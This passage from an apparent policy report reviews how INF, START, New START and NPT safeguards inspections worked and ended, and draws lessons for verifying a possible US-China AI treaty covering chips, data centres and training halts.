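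Until the summer, both sides expected to keep 100 warheads each on missiles of this kind. On 22 July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide. On 25 August the United States dropped resident inspectors at missile factories from its inspection plan and limited the plan's challenge inspections to a few facilities.

American officials said the United States wanted to limit on-site inspections mainly because of opposition from intelligence agencies and European allies, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted no challenge inspections anywhere that Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger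 said the Soviets might use verification to acquire American technology unconnected with the treaty.

According to Time magazine, some hard-liners had seen the original demand as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement, and the agencies resisted it when they began to fear that the Soviets would accept it. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a factory owned by the missile manufacturer Martin Marietta "drove our people up the wall". Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, said nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections of American facilities would involve.

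The State Department gave a different explanation. Its spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that a total ban was easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads, and that a factory that would have to close did not need monitoring. This is a good reason for withdrawing the factory inspectors but a weaker one for restricting challenge inspections, since a hidden site is the obvious place to cheat once the declared ones have gone. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledges both motives. It says that after July, Washington weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against giving Soviet inspectors access to sensitive facilities and private property, and decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

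The final treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at installations it covered, so nobody learned whether Moscow would have honoured the original demand. The reversal extended to other weapons. On the day of the signing, Marshal Sergey Akhromeev offered inspections to count the bombs on each side's bombers, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

A proposal for Chinese inspectors in American AI laboratories would probably meet the same kind of resistance. In March 1987 the United States was demanding that the Soviet Union accept inspections, which posed no risk to American agencies while Moscow seemed certain to refuse. By August those agencies had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own buildings.

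### How the inspections worked

The two governments first exchanged data. Each declared the number, locations and dimensions of its missiles and launchers, and supplied photographs and site diagrams. The Soviet Union handed over its figures in four instalments between 26 October and 2 December 1987. The Americans learned a lot from them, since they had never had a direct look at an SS-20.

Inspectors then checked the declarations in baseline inspections during July and August 1988. American teams made 114 visits covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet teams made 31 visits to 21 American sites. Some of these sites were in Western Europe, so the United States had needed the consent of the five allies that hosted its missiles.

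In the elimination inspections that followed, each side watched the other destroy its missiles. Crews blew up or burned the ballistic missiles, crushed what was left, and cut up the cruise missiles. The Soviet Union could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. Before destroying a missile, its owner removed and kept the nuclear device and the guidance system, so inspectors never had to examine the most secret parts. The shorter-range missiles had to be destroyed within 18 months and the others within three years. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* shows the American and Soviet team chiefs signing a joint report in May 1991, after the Soviet Union had destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s.

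After a base or support facility had given up its missiles, a close-out inspection confirmed that the work there had stopped. Either side could then return at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The Soviets initially wanted more time to prepare a site for visitors, but the Americans insisted on surprise, and the time between naming a site and arriving there fell to a few hours.

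The two sides had also disagreed about what inspectors should do on site. At first the Soviet negotiators thought inspectors should count the missiles their hosts showed them. Under the final rules, inspectors could look into any structure or container large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher. This made missiles harder to hide but also protected the host's other secrets, because inspectors had no right to open anything smaller. Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout.

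### Votkinsk and Magna

The United States had dropped factory monitoring in August because it assumed that the factories would close. In October Soviet negotiators disclosed that one would stay open. The plant at Votkinsk, in a closed city near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had very similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. An SS-20 could therefore leave the factory inside an SS-25 canister without an observer at the gate noticing.

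Moscow proposed that American inspectors watch the gate, reviving an American idea from March. The National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* credits the Americans with insisting on this arrangement, which is compatible with the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's account that the Soviets proposed it. In return, Soviet inspectors would watch Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

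The INF Treaty allowed portal monitoring, in which resident inspectors continuously watch everything that leaves a factory. From July 1988, each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check departing vehicles but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

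Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the length of its second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year they could pick a missile and look inside the open end of its canister. The Soviet managers didn't know which missiles the inspectors would choose, so any hidden SS-20 might be discovered.

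Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate could not detect SS-20s already hidden at an SS-25 base, so the Soviet Union agreed to open the roofs of its missile garages and wheel out the missiles for satellites to photograph, up to six times a year at American request. The United States used all six requests in the first year, and each time the missiles stayed in the open for 12 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). At the bases, inspectors could also measure the neutrons coming from a closed canister. The three warheads of an SS-20 give off a different pattern from the single warhead of an SS-25, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without learning the warhead's design.

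The Soviet inspectors at Magna had a simpler job. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered or left the plant each week, and any that could hold a Pershing II stage had to stop for inspection. At first the inspectors measured vehicles with a tape and a fixed rod. They also gave talks to local clubs and played sports with residents, but they could not visit private homes.

Magna made nothing that resembled a banned missile in the way the SS-25 did, and Washington chose the plant for reciprocity. This affected daily life at Votkinsk, where Soviet officials often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. The American commanders at Votkinsk sometimes flew to Magna to check on conditions there.

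### The dispute over CargoScan

The main American instrument at Votkinsk was CargoScan, an X-ray machine for railcars that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. It could not run until Soviet engineers built its housing and Soviet officials approved the equipment and operating procedures. The Moscow Times (2015) attributes the delay to the machine's complexity and to long negotiations over details. In Washington, Senator Jesse Helms and other treaty opponents cited the delay as proof that verification did not work.

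In December 1989 the two governments agreed on further rules for inspections in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. But the quarrel at Votkinsk reached a crisis in March 1990, when Soviet officials refused to allow an American check at the plant. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two sides then agreed on new procedures, and by the end of the month CargoScan was scanning railcars.

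The inspectors worked without their most important machine for almost 21 months. They still had patrols, cameras and the right to open eight canisters a year, and the SS-20 was an old design that the Soviet Union had little reason to build in secret. A similar delay would be more serious if an AI treaty relied on a network tap or a sealed cluster, because the models under inspection might be a generation or two out of date by the time the equipment was approved and working.

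### What the inspections achieved

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors had carried out 452 inspections, not including the permanent watch at Votkinsk, according to a count made after the Soviet collapse and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. American officials had escorted 270 foreign teams in the same period. Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspection agency, said in 1989 that some people considered INF verification "a picnic" compared with what a treaty on long-range strategic missiles would require.

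But inspectors were unlikely to find missiles outside the sites that Moscow had declared. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany secretly had 24 SS-23s, a Soviet-made missile of a type that the treaty banned. American teams had carried out baseline inspections in East Germany less than two years earlier, but at the declared sites. American officials said a transfer after the agreement would be a violation. If the transfer came earlier, the Soviet Union could argue that the missiles belonged to a country outside the treaty.

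The treaty had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. American inspectors stayed longer at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles. The final dispute had begun by 2013, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, and Russia denied it. By then the treaty no longer gave either side the right to visit the other's bases, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, which it could not fully publish. The United States announced its withdrawal in October 2018, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

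The old INF inspections might not have settled this dispute anyway, because inspectors recognised known missiles by their dimensions, and the dispute was about how far a new missile could fly. AI inspectors would have a similar problem under a treaty that limited what models can do, since counting chips does not show how capable a model is.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so a single SS-20 outside the declared sites would have been a violation. Few AI proposals are that simple. The closest is Plan A's initial halt to all new training. But companies could still run existing models on the same chips during the halt. As at Votkinsk, inspectors would have to distinguish a banned activity from a permitted one that looks like it, but they would have to do so in every large data centre instead of at one factory and a set of missile bases.

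The number of sites to inspect would depend on the treaty. American inspectors had to cover 129 Soviet sites at the start, many more than there are companies developing frontier models, so inspecting whole labs would be manageable by this measure. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would be much harder to enforce, because that many chips can fit in an ordinary office.

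Missiles are also easy to count because they are metres long, and a crushed missile cannot be used again. Chips are smaller but still countable, and a government could destroy or disable them in front of inspectors. However, an owner who deletes weights or algorithms in front of an inspector may have another copy.

The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal strategic nuclear forces, but under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles. It accepted this because neither side would have any of the banned missiles left and the Pershing IIs would leave Europe. A freeze on AI training, by contrast, would leave the United States ahead of China, with better models and more of the best chips.

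Portal monitoring also relied on the fact that a banned missile had to leave the factory to be of military use. Inspectors could therefore check for banned missiles at the gate without seeing the secrets inside. The same method should work at a chip factory, where the products also have to leave. It suits a data centre less well, because a company that trained a forbidden model could use it for AI research in the same building.

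## START and New START: inspection quotas, and China's refusal to join

Treaties on longer-range nuclear weapons were harder to verify than the INF Treaty's total ban, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and inspectors had to confirm how many. Most AI proposals would raise the same difficulty. The United States and Russia inspected each other's long-range forces under START I from 1995 to 2009 and under New START from 2011 to 2020. China has never let a rival count its nuclear weapons.

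### What START I added

President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, but inspectors did not have to count every warhead. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each launcher, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

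START used 82 types of notification and 12 types of inspection to check those numbers, according to *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992), a report for the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Inspectors could check the original declarations, visit new facilities, look at the warheads on a chosen missile, and examine mobile missiles after an exercise had dispersed them. Resident inspectors also watched the gates of factories that assembled mobile missiles, as they had under the INF Treaty. Both sides had to share telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight.

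Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the American inspection agency said the exchange of information was the heart of the treaty, and inspections were there to verify that information. Russian teams were about to start visiting 38 American facilities, some of which had until recently been closed even to ordinary Americans.

### Protecting American secrets

American officials were weighing what their own inspectors could learn about the Soviet Union against what Soviet inspectors might learn about the United States. In a 1989 note to President Bush on the START negotiations (*Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*), his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, made the American position on mobile missiles depend partly on resolving verification concerns. Intelligence agencies worried more about what Soviet inspectors might learn on their visits.

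The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, wanted several of its facilities exempted from suspect-site inspections, START's version of the challenge inspection. In papers that have since been declassified, it argued for balancing the benefits of verification against the risks to unrelated security programmes. The satellites also monitored arms control agreements, so inspections that exposed them could have made the treaty harder to verify.

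The office expected Washington to have a right to refuse visits to sites that the treaty did not list, but a refusal could suggest to the Soviets that a site held something secret. In another paper, the National Reconnaissance Office pointed out that officials would have to answer Soviet requests without revealing that a sensitive programme existed or what it could do. An AI company that also works for intelligence agencies would face the same problem, because closing one floor to Chinese inspectors would show them where it did its sensitive work.

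START inspectors would be visiting Vandenberg, an Air Force base in California where the National Reconnaissance Office had secret equipment. According to the office, an internal study recommended keeping the equipment out of sight during inspections and otherwise maintaining a low profile. The study also advised against overreacting to inspectors, who would come only occasionally and stay briefly.

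START listed only three suspect sites on each side, according to Thomson. The Senate Intelligence Committee held a closed hearing on the treaty's counterintelligence risks in July 1992, and the Senate approved the treaty that October. The United States had accepted frequent visits to declared missile sites, where it could prepare, but kept surprise visits elsewhere to a minimum.

### Why New START needed fewer inspections

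START I expired in December 2009. The following April, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The annual quota of short-notice inspections fell from 28 to 18.

New START covered 35 Russian sites, down from the 70 that START I had covered in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Each visit also achieved more, because New START combined two inspections that were separate under START I, one to update the data on a base and one to check the warheads on a missile, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains.

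Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, said New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility as START. That is true only if each combined visit counts as two inspections. Otherwise the yearly rate rose from 0.4 inspections per facility to about 0.5, an increase of less than a third.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that START's inspections were meant to deter and detect cheating as well as confirm the numbers, and that the political relationship with Russia changed after the Cold War. New START dropped START's permanent monitoring of missile factories. But it was stricter about warheads, because each side had to declare how many were on each missile and let the other check.

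A first AI agreement would need inspections closer to START I's than to New START's lighter regime. When New START was signed in 2010, American inspectors already had 15 years of START data on Russian missiles, but neither Washington nor Beijing has any inspection data on the other's data centres.

### An inspection at a missile base

The quota of 18 was made up of ten Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). A Type One visit to a Russian intercontinental missile base shows how the rules worked.

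The United States gave Russia about 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors was coming, and the inspectors named the base only after landing in Russia. The base then had to stop moving missiles in or out while Russian escorts brought the team there.

Under New START, the United States and Russia kept a database of their weapons and updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a code that its owner had reported to the other side. Inspectors arrived with a list of these codes and could check the code on a missile against it. A code that was missing from the list or appeared in two places would have been evidence of a hidden weapon.

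At the base, the Russians said how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Before the inspectors saw it, Russian crews could put a separate cover over each warhead to hide its design. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the number the Russians had declared. If the Russians said one of the objects was not a warhead, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear.

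Managed access worked best here because the inspectors needed only a number and the host could hide everything else. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre in much the same way, but they could not find out what the chips are computing unless network taps or attestation can reveal that while hiding the rest, as the covers did.

Inspectors saw few missiles in a year, so inspections relied on deterring cheating. Edward Warner, the Defense Secretary's representative at the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other could uncover false reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. If 10% of Russia's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random checks in a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only 1% had, the chance would have been about 10%. Washington could accept those odds because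 a few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has 1,550. A government that believed a single hidden training run could be decisive would want much better odds.

The United States and Russia each used their full quota of 18 inspections in New START's first year, and together they exchanged 1,800 notifications, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Each country had to notify the other whenever one of its heavy bombers left its home country for more than 24 hours. By the time inspections stopped in 2020, the two sides had carried out 328, equal to about nine years of full quotas. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

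### How access ended

Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. They stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, when the United States tried to restart the visits, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, calling the move temporary. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented Russian inspectors from reaching the United States, while American inspectors could still reach Russia.

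On 21 February 2023 Russia suspended New START. President Vladimir Putin said he could not allow American inspections of nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, which inspectors had a right to visit. Coe and Vaynman's theory centres on this fear that inspections will help an enemy attack. Putin may have exaggerated it, since suspending the treaty was also a way to put pressure on a government that was arming Ukraine.

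Moscow said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits, and in September 2025 it proposed that both sides do so for a year after the treaty expired. The proposal did not include the return of inspectors. President Donald Trump called the idea good, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), but the Arms Control Association says the United States never responded. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a legal limit for the first time in more than half a century.

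### What has replaced New START

Nothing had replaced the treaty by the time Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said Russian and American negotiators had agreed on the need to start new talks quickly. Its spokesman, Peskov, ruled out an informal extension of the old limits. American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned a separate meeting with Chinese officials the next day. But DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that Peskov was still complaining in late September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

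The Shenzhen summit was the first time the leaders of China, Russia and the United States had all met. In their statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement contains no limits, data exchanges or inspections. It also does not mention AI, although eight days earlier The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

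### Why China refuses to be counted

The Trump administration wants China in any new nuclear treaty, and Beijing refuses. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the Chinese government's first white paper on arms control in 20 years, sets out Beijing's position.

The most familiar reason for China's refusal is the small size of its arsenal, which the government says it keeps "at the minimum level required for national security". Outside estimates put China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads, and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. This gap makes a fair limit hard to design. New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads is more than twice China's entire estimated stockpile, so applying it to all three countries would permit a large Chinese build-up, while a freeze at present numbers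 would leave China permanently behind.

China says the larger nuclear powers should make cuts first. The white paper assigns the countries with the biggest arsenals "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and calls on them to make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. It says all nuclear-weapon states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but does not give an arsenal size at which that would happen, so Beijing can decide for itself when the United States and Russia have cut enough.

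The third reason is secrecy, which Chinese officials present as a different kind of openness. China's State Council Information Office says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and that "transparency in intentions and policies" matters most in present conditions. It gives China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical example. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks detailed transparency about the arsenal was never likely.

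Secrecy has a military logic for China. A country that promises not to strike first needs some of its missiles to survive an attack. If its force is small, secrecy helps, because an enemy that does not know how many missiles there are, or where they are, cannot be sure of destroying them all. Giving inspectors an accurate list would reduce that uncertainty. American missile defences add to China's concern, since they might stop the few missiles that survived. The white paper stresses the survivability of China's forces and objects at length to Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, though it does not explicitly make this argument for secrecy.

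Beijing accepts some verification. It supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, provided the treaty is multilateral and all the key countries take part. China has also admitted international inspectors to some of its civil nuclear sites. It seems to object mainly to letting a much stronger rival count its weapons. In the white paper, Beijing also complains that "a certain country", plainly the United States, withdrew from the INF Treaty and an earlier treaty on missile defence. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that Washington would leave a new agreement too, and keep what its inspectors had learned.

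American officials reply that China's arsenal is growing too fast to ignore. The Los Angeles Times reports that it grew from 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600 in 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an agreement that left out this build-up would make the United States and its allies less safe. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that American officials also complain about Chinese secrecy and accuse Beijing of covert nuclear tests, which Beijing denies.

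The growth of China's arsenal is good evidence against its claim that it keeps only a minimum force, but the United States still has about eight times as many warheads. Washington has not offered the deep cuts that Beijing wants first. It also made those cuts look less likely by letting New START expire without accepting even a temporary extension of its limits.

China softened its position slightly in 2026. In February its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, was still ruling out three-way negotiations. In November Xi attended the summit, agreed to the dialogue on nuclear risks, and proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. But according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China still insists that the other two make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. A dialogue about risks also does not require China to reveal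 how many warheads it has.

### What war and weakness would mean for AI inspections

The New START record suggests that inspections can survive years of bad relations but not a war. The claim about bad relations is well supported, because teams kept visiting for six years after Russia annexed Crimea. The claim about war is less certain, because the pandemic had already stopped inspections almost two years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war only prevented them from resuming. Russia might have found it harder to expel inspectors who were still visiting regularly, although Putin's reasons for refusing inspections would have applied to those visits too. The United States was only supplying Ukraine, so a direct conflict between the United States and China, over Taiwan for example, would be a stronger reason to shut inspectors out.

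Losing inspection access would also damage an AI treaty more than it damaged New START. Because missile silos don't move, each side could still watch the other's by satellite after inspections stopped in 2020. If the United States lost access to Chinese data centres, it could still see that they were drawing power, but not whether the chips were being used for training again.

China's refusal suggests that the weaker party generally has the most to lose from having its weapons counted, since a small nuclear force depends on uncertainty. But weakness is probably not the whole explanation, because China has shown little sign of becoming more willing as its arsenal tripled. Beijing may also want the freedom to keep building. The stronger party can have a great deal to lose too, as the American spy-satellite agency's objections to START show.

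Which side would lose more from AI inspections depends on what inspectors examined. A chip count would be more awkward for China, which has fewer chips, and could show Washington how well its export controls are working. Access to research records would hurt the United States more, because its companies are ahead and have more methods worth copying. Secrecy also helps a weak AI power less than a weak nuclear one. A hidden missile deters an attack because it might survive to retaliate, but a hidden data centre protects China only if China expects the United States to bomb or sabotage the ones it can find. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres would give Beijing that reason to hide some of them.

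## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: weapon states that chose what to open

China has never let a rival count its nuclear weapons, but it voluntarily admits international inspectors to some of its civil nuclear plants, as does the United States. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires inspections in almost every country except the five it recognises as nuclear powers, and those five have decided for themselves which sites to open.

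### Two classes of member

The five are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire one and must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III of the treaty, which the IAEA quotes in its agreement with Iran, places the duty to accept them only on "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party".

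Members without nuclear weapons received two promises in return. Article IV offers them help with civil nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members, including the weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The IAEA checks that the members without nuclear weapons keep their commitments, but no inspectorate checks progress on disarmament.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how safeguards work. A state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material, check the buildings' layout and keep the sites under surveillance. Much of this is stocktaking. If a fuel plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 88, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing two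 tonnes.

### Why the weapon states opened some sites

In 1967, while governments were still negotiating the NPT, Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to inspections that only some countries would have to accept. Their worry was largely commercial, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a State Department history and treaty text. They feared that inspectors would interrupt work at their nuclear plants and learn their trade secrets, while American competitors carried on undisturbed. By the end of the year, the dispute threatened to keep major industrial countries out of the treaty.

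President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself. The United States would admit the IAEA to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed how important the offers were, and both later joined the treaty.

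Johnson's offer was the origin of voluntary-offer safeguards, inspections that a weapon state accepts only at facilities it has chosen to list. Ordinary safeguards are meant to detect a secret bomb programme. The United States openly made nuclear weapons, so inspections of its reactors were meant instead to show West German and Japanese companies that American companies bore the same burden.

The United States and Britain had as many facilities eligible for inspection as all the countries without nuclear weapons put together, so the IAEA would have had to double its safeguards budget to inspect them all. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and the IAEA adopted those criteria.

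China had other reasons. It offered to open civil sites in 1985, a year after joining the IAEA, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and seven years before it joined the NPT. China and the United States had signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement two months earlier, so access to foreign technology was probably part of the motive.

### Who chooses the sites

The American safeguards agreement, which the IAEA calls INFCIRC/288, took effect in December 1980. The United States alone decides which facilities to list as eligible for inspection, and the IAEA alone chooses which of those to inspect, though it must not favour one American company over a similar one. The United States can take a facility off the list, or move nuclear material from a listed facility to one that inspectors may not enter.

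The United States listed more than 200 facilities as eligible for inspection. The IAEA began with two power reactors and a fuel plant, and until 1988 it replaced them with others about every two years. At that rate, inspecting them all would have taken more than 130 years, but the IAEA concentrated on the plants that foreign competitors cared about most. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American plant that made fuel for commercial power reactors, either for full inspection or for lighter checks on records and design.

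The voluntary offer sometimes gave inspectors access to sensitive places. Between August 1983 and July 1985 they could make unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of the uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Enrichment makes reactor fuel and, if taken further, bomb material. In 1993 President Bill Clinton promised safeguards on nuclear material that the armed forces no longer needed. The IAEA then safeguarded highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, two sites in the American weapons complex. Washington had already declared this material surplus, so inspectors learned little about the arsenal that remained.

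China's agreement, INFCIRC/369, took effect in September 1989. Its text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), covers only the peaceful facilities that China designates, whereas the American agreement covers every nuclear facility except those tied to national security. China can add or remove facilities as it sees fit, and the IAEA selects facilities from that list. To withdraw nuclear material from an inspected plant, China notifies the IAEA, and safeguards on that material end. Either side can terminate the agreement with six months' notice if, after consultation, it decides that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

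China has offered far fewer facilities for inspection than the United States, partly because it had fewer to offer. In 2003 it told NPT members that it had submitted nine facilities and that the IAEA was safeguarding three, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. By April 2026 it had submitted 30, including several kinds of reactor, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

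The treaty does not forbid the United States or China to make nuclear weapons, so inspectors cannot catch either government breaching it by making them secretly. At most, they can discover that material has left a selected plant without the required notice. In its report for 2024, the IAEA limited its conclusion about the five weapon states to "nuclear material in selected facilities".

### What the Additional Protocols allow

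After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with a Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's safeguards agreement that requires the country to provide more information and lets inspectors visit more places. These extra visits are called complementary access.

Countries without nuclear weapons again asked what the nuclear powers would accept. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) recounts that the weapon states at first wanted the protocol's title to limit it to other countries. Russia said that inspecting the weapon states' many facilities would cost too much. Japan and Germany insisted on "a certain degree of parallelism" between the two groups' commitments.

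Under the compromise, each weapon state would choose its own measures. Australia wanted them to consult the IAEA before choosing, but China and Russia objected, and the final text left consultation out. In May 1997 Clinton promised to accept the entire protocol except where it involved information or locations of direct national security significance. China offered only measures linked to the activities of countries without nuclear weapons, and did not offer complementary access. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA's board could not have agreed on the protocol without the weapon states' commitments.

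The US and Chinese protocols differ in what each government must report. The United States declares nuclear fuel research, factories that make enrichment equipment, uranium mines, the buildings on each listed site and its general plans for the next ten years. But it declares only unclassified activities that it is also prepared to let inspectors verify, as the State Department told the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). China offered to report on its dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Britain's protocol (UK government, 2024) shows how reporting can be tied to those countries. Britain reports government-backed fuel research done for, with or "otherwise relevant to" one of them, which can leave purely domestic research unreported.

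The two countries' protocols differ more on access. In the United States, inspectors can ask to see any place on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere, since dust may contain traces of secret nuclear work. China's protocol has no provision for such visits, known as complementary access, according to Hiroshima for Peace, which adds that the United States was the first weapon state to host one. The Chinese protocol therefore gives inspectors no right to go and check a declaration that looks wrong.

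American inspections also have a large gap, the national-security exclusion. The United States has sole discretion to withhold any activity, location or information that it considers to have direct national security significance, and the department concerned makes the decision. The State Department told senators that the United States would keep some nuclear material and activities undeclared, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this. It also said the United States would refuse environmental sampling at current and former weapons sites. China has less need for such an exclusion because it never accepted the visits that the exclusion would block.

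When the United States lets inspectors near secret work, it can use managed access, which allows it to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict the inspectors' instruments and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. These precautions make sense in a nuclear plant, where inspectors come to look at uranium, but in an AI laboratory most of the evidence is on the computers, so logging them off would defeat the inspection.

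China's protocol came into force on 28 March 2002, three years after China signed it, and Beijing points out that it was the first weapon state to bring one into force. The United States had signed six months before China, but its protocol did not take effect until 2009. China probably finished sooner partly because it had promised less than the United States had.

### What the exemption achieved

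The exemption let the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain join the NPT at the start, because none of them would have signed a treaty that treated their arsenals as violations. But the exemption was not enough to attract France or China, which stayed out until 1992.

The exemption also did little harm to the treaty's main purpose of stopping more countries from getting the bomb. Baker notes that almost all the states without nuclear weapons in 1968 joined the treaty and did not develop them afterwards. Four countries that never joined, or later left, did build them. Full inspection of American and British civil plants would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget without making it much easier to detect a new nuclear power.

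But the largest nuclear programmes have remained outside the inspection system. The IAEA has no authority to count American or Russian warheads.

Many governments resent this arrangement. India refused to join the NPT because it considered the division between weapon states and other states discriminatory, and it later built nuclear weapons. During the protocol negotiations, Egypt asked for safeguards to apply "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner". The State Department assured senators that the American protocol contained "no arms control or disarmament undertakings". In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the five weapon states has joined it.

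China benefits from the exemption but shares part of the complaint. In its April 2026 report, it again called for the largest nuclear powers to make deep cuts to their arsenals.

### Whether an AI treaty could exempt its leaders

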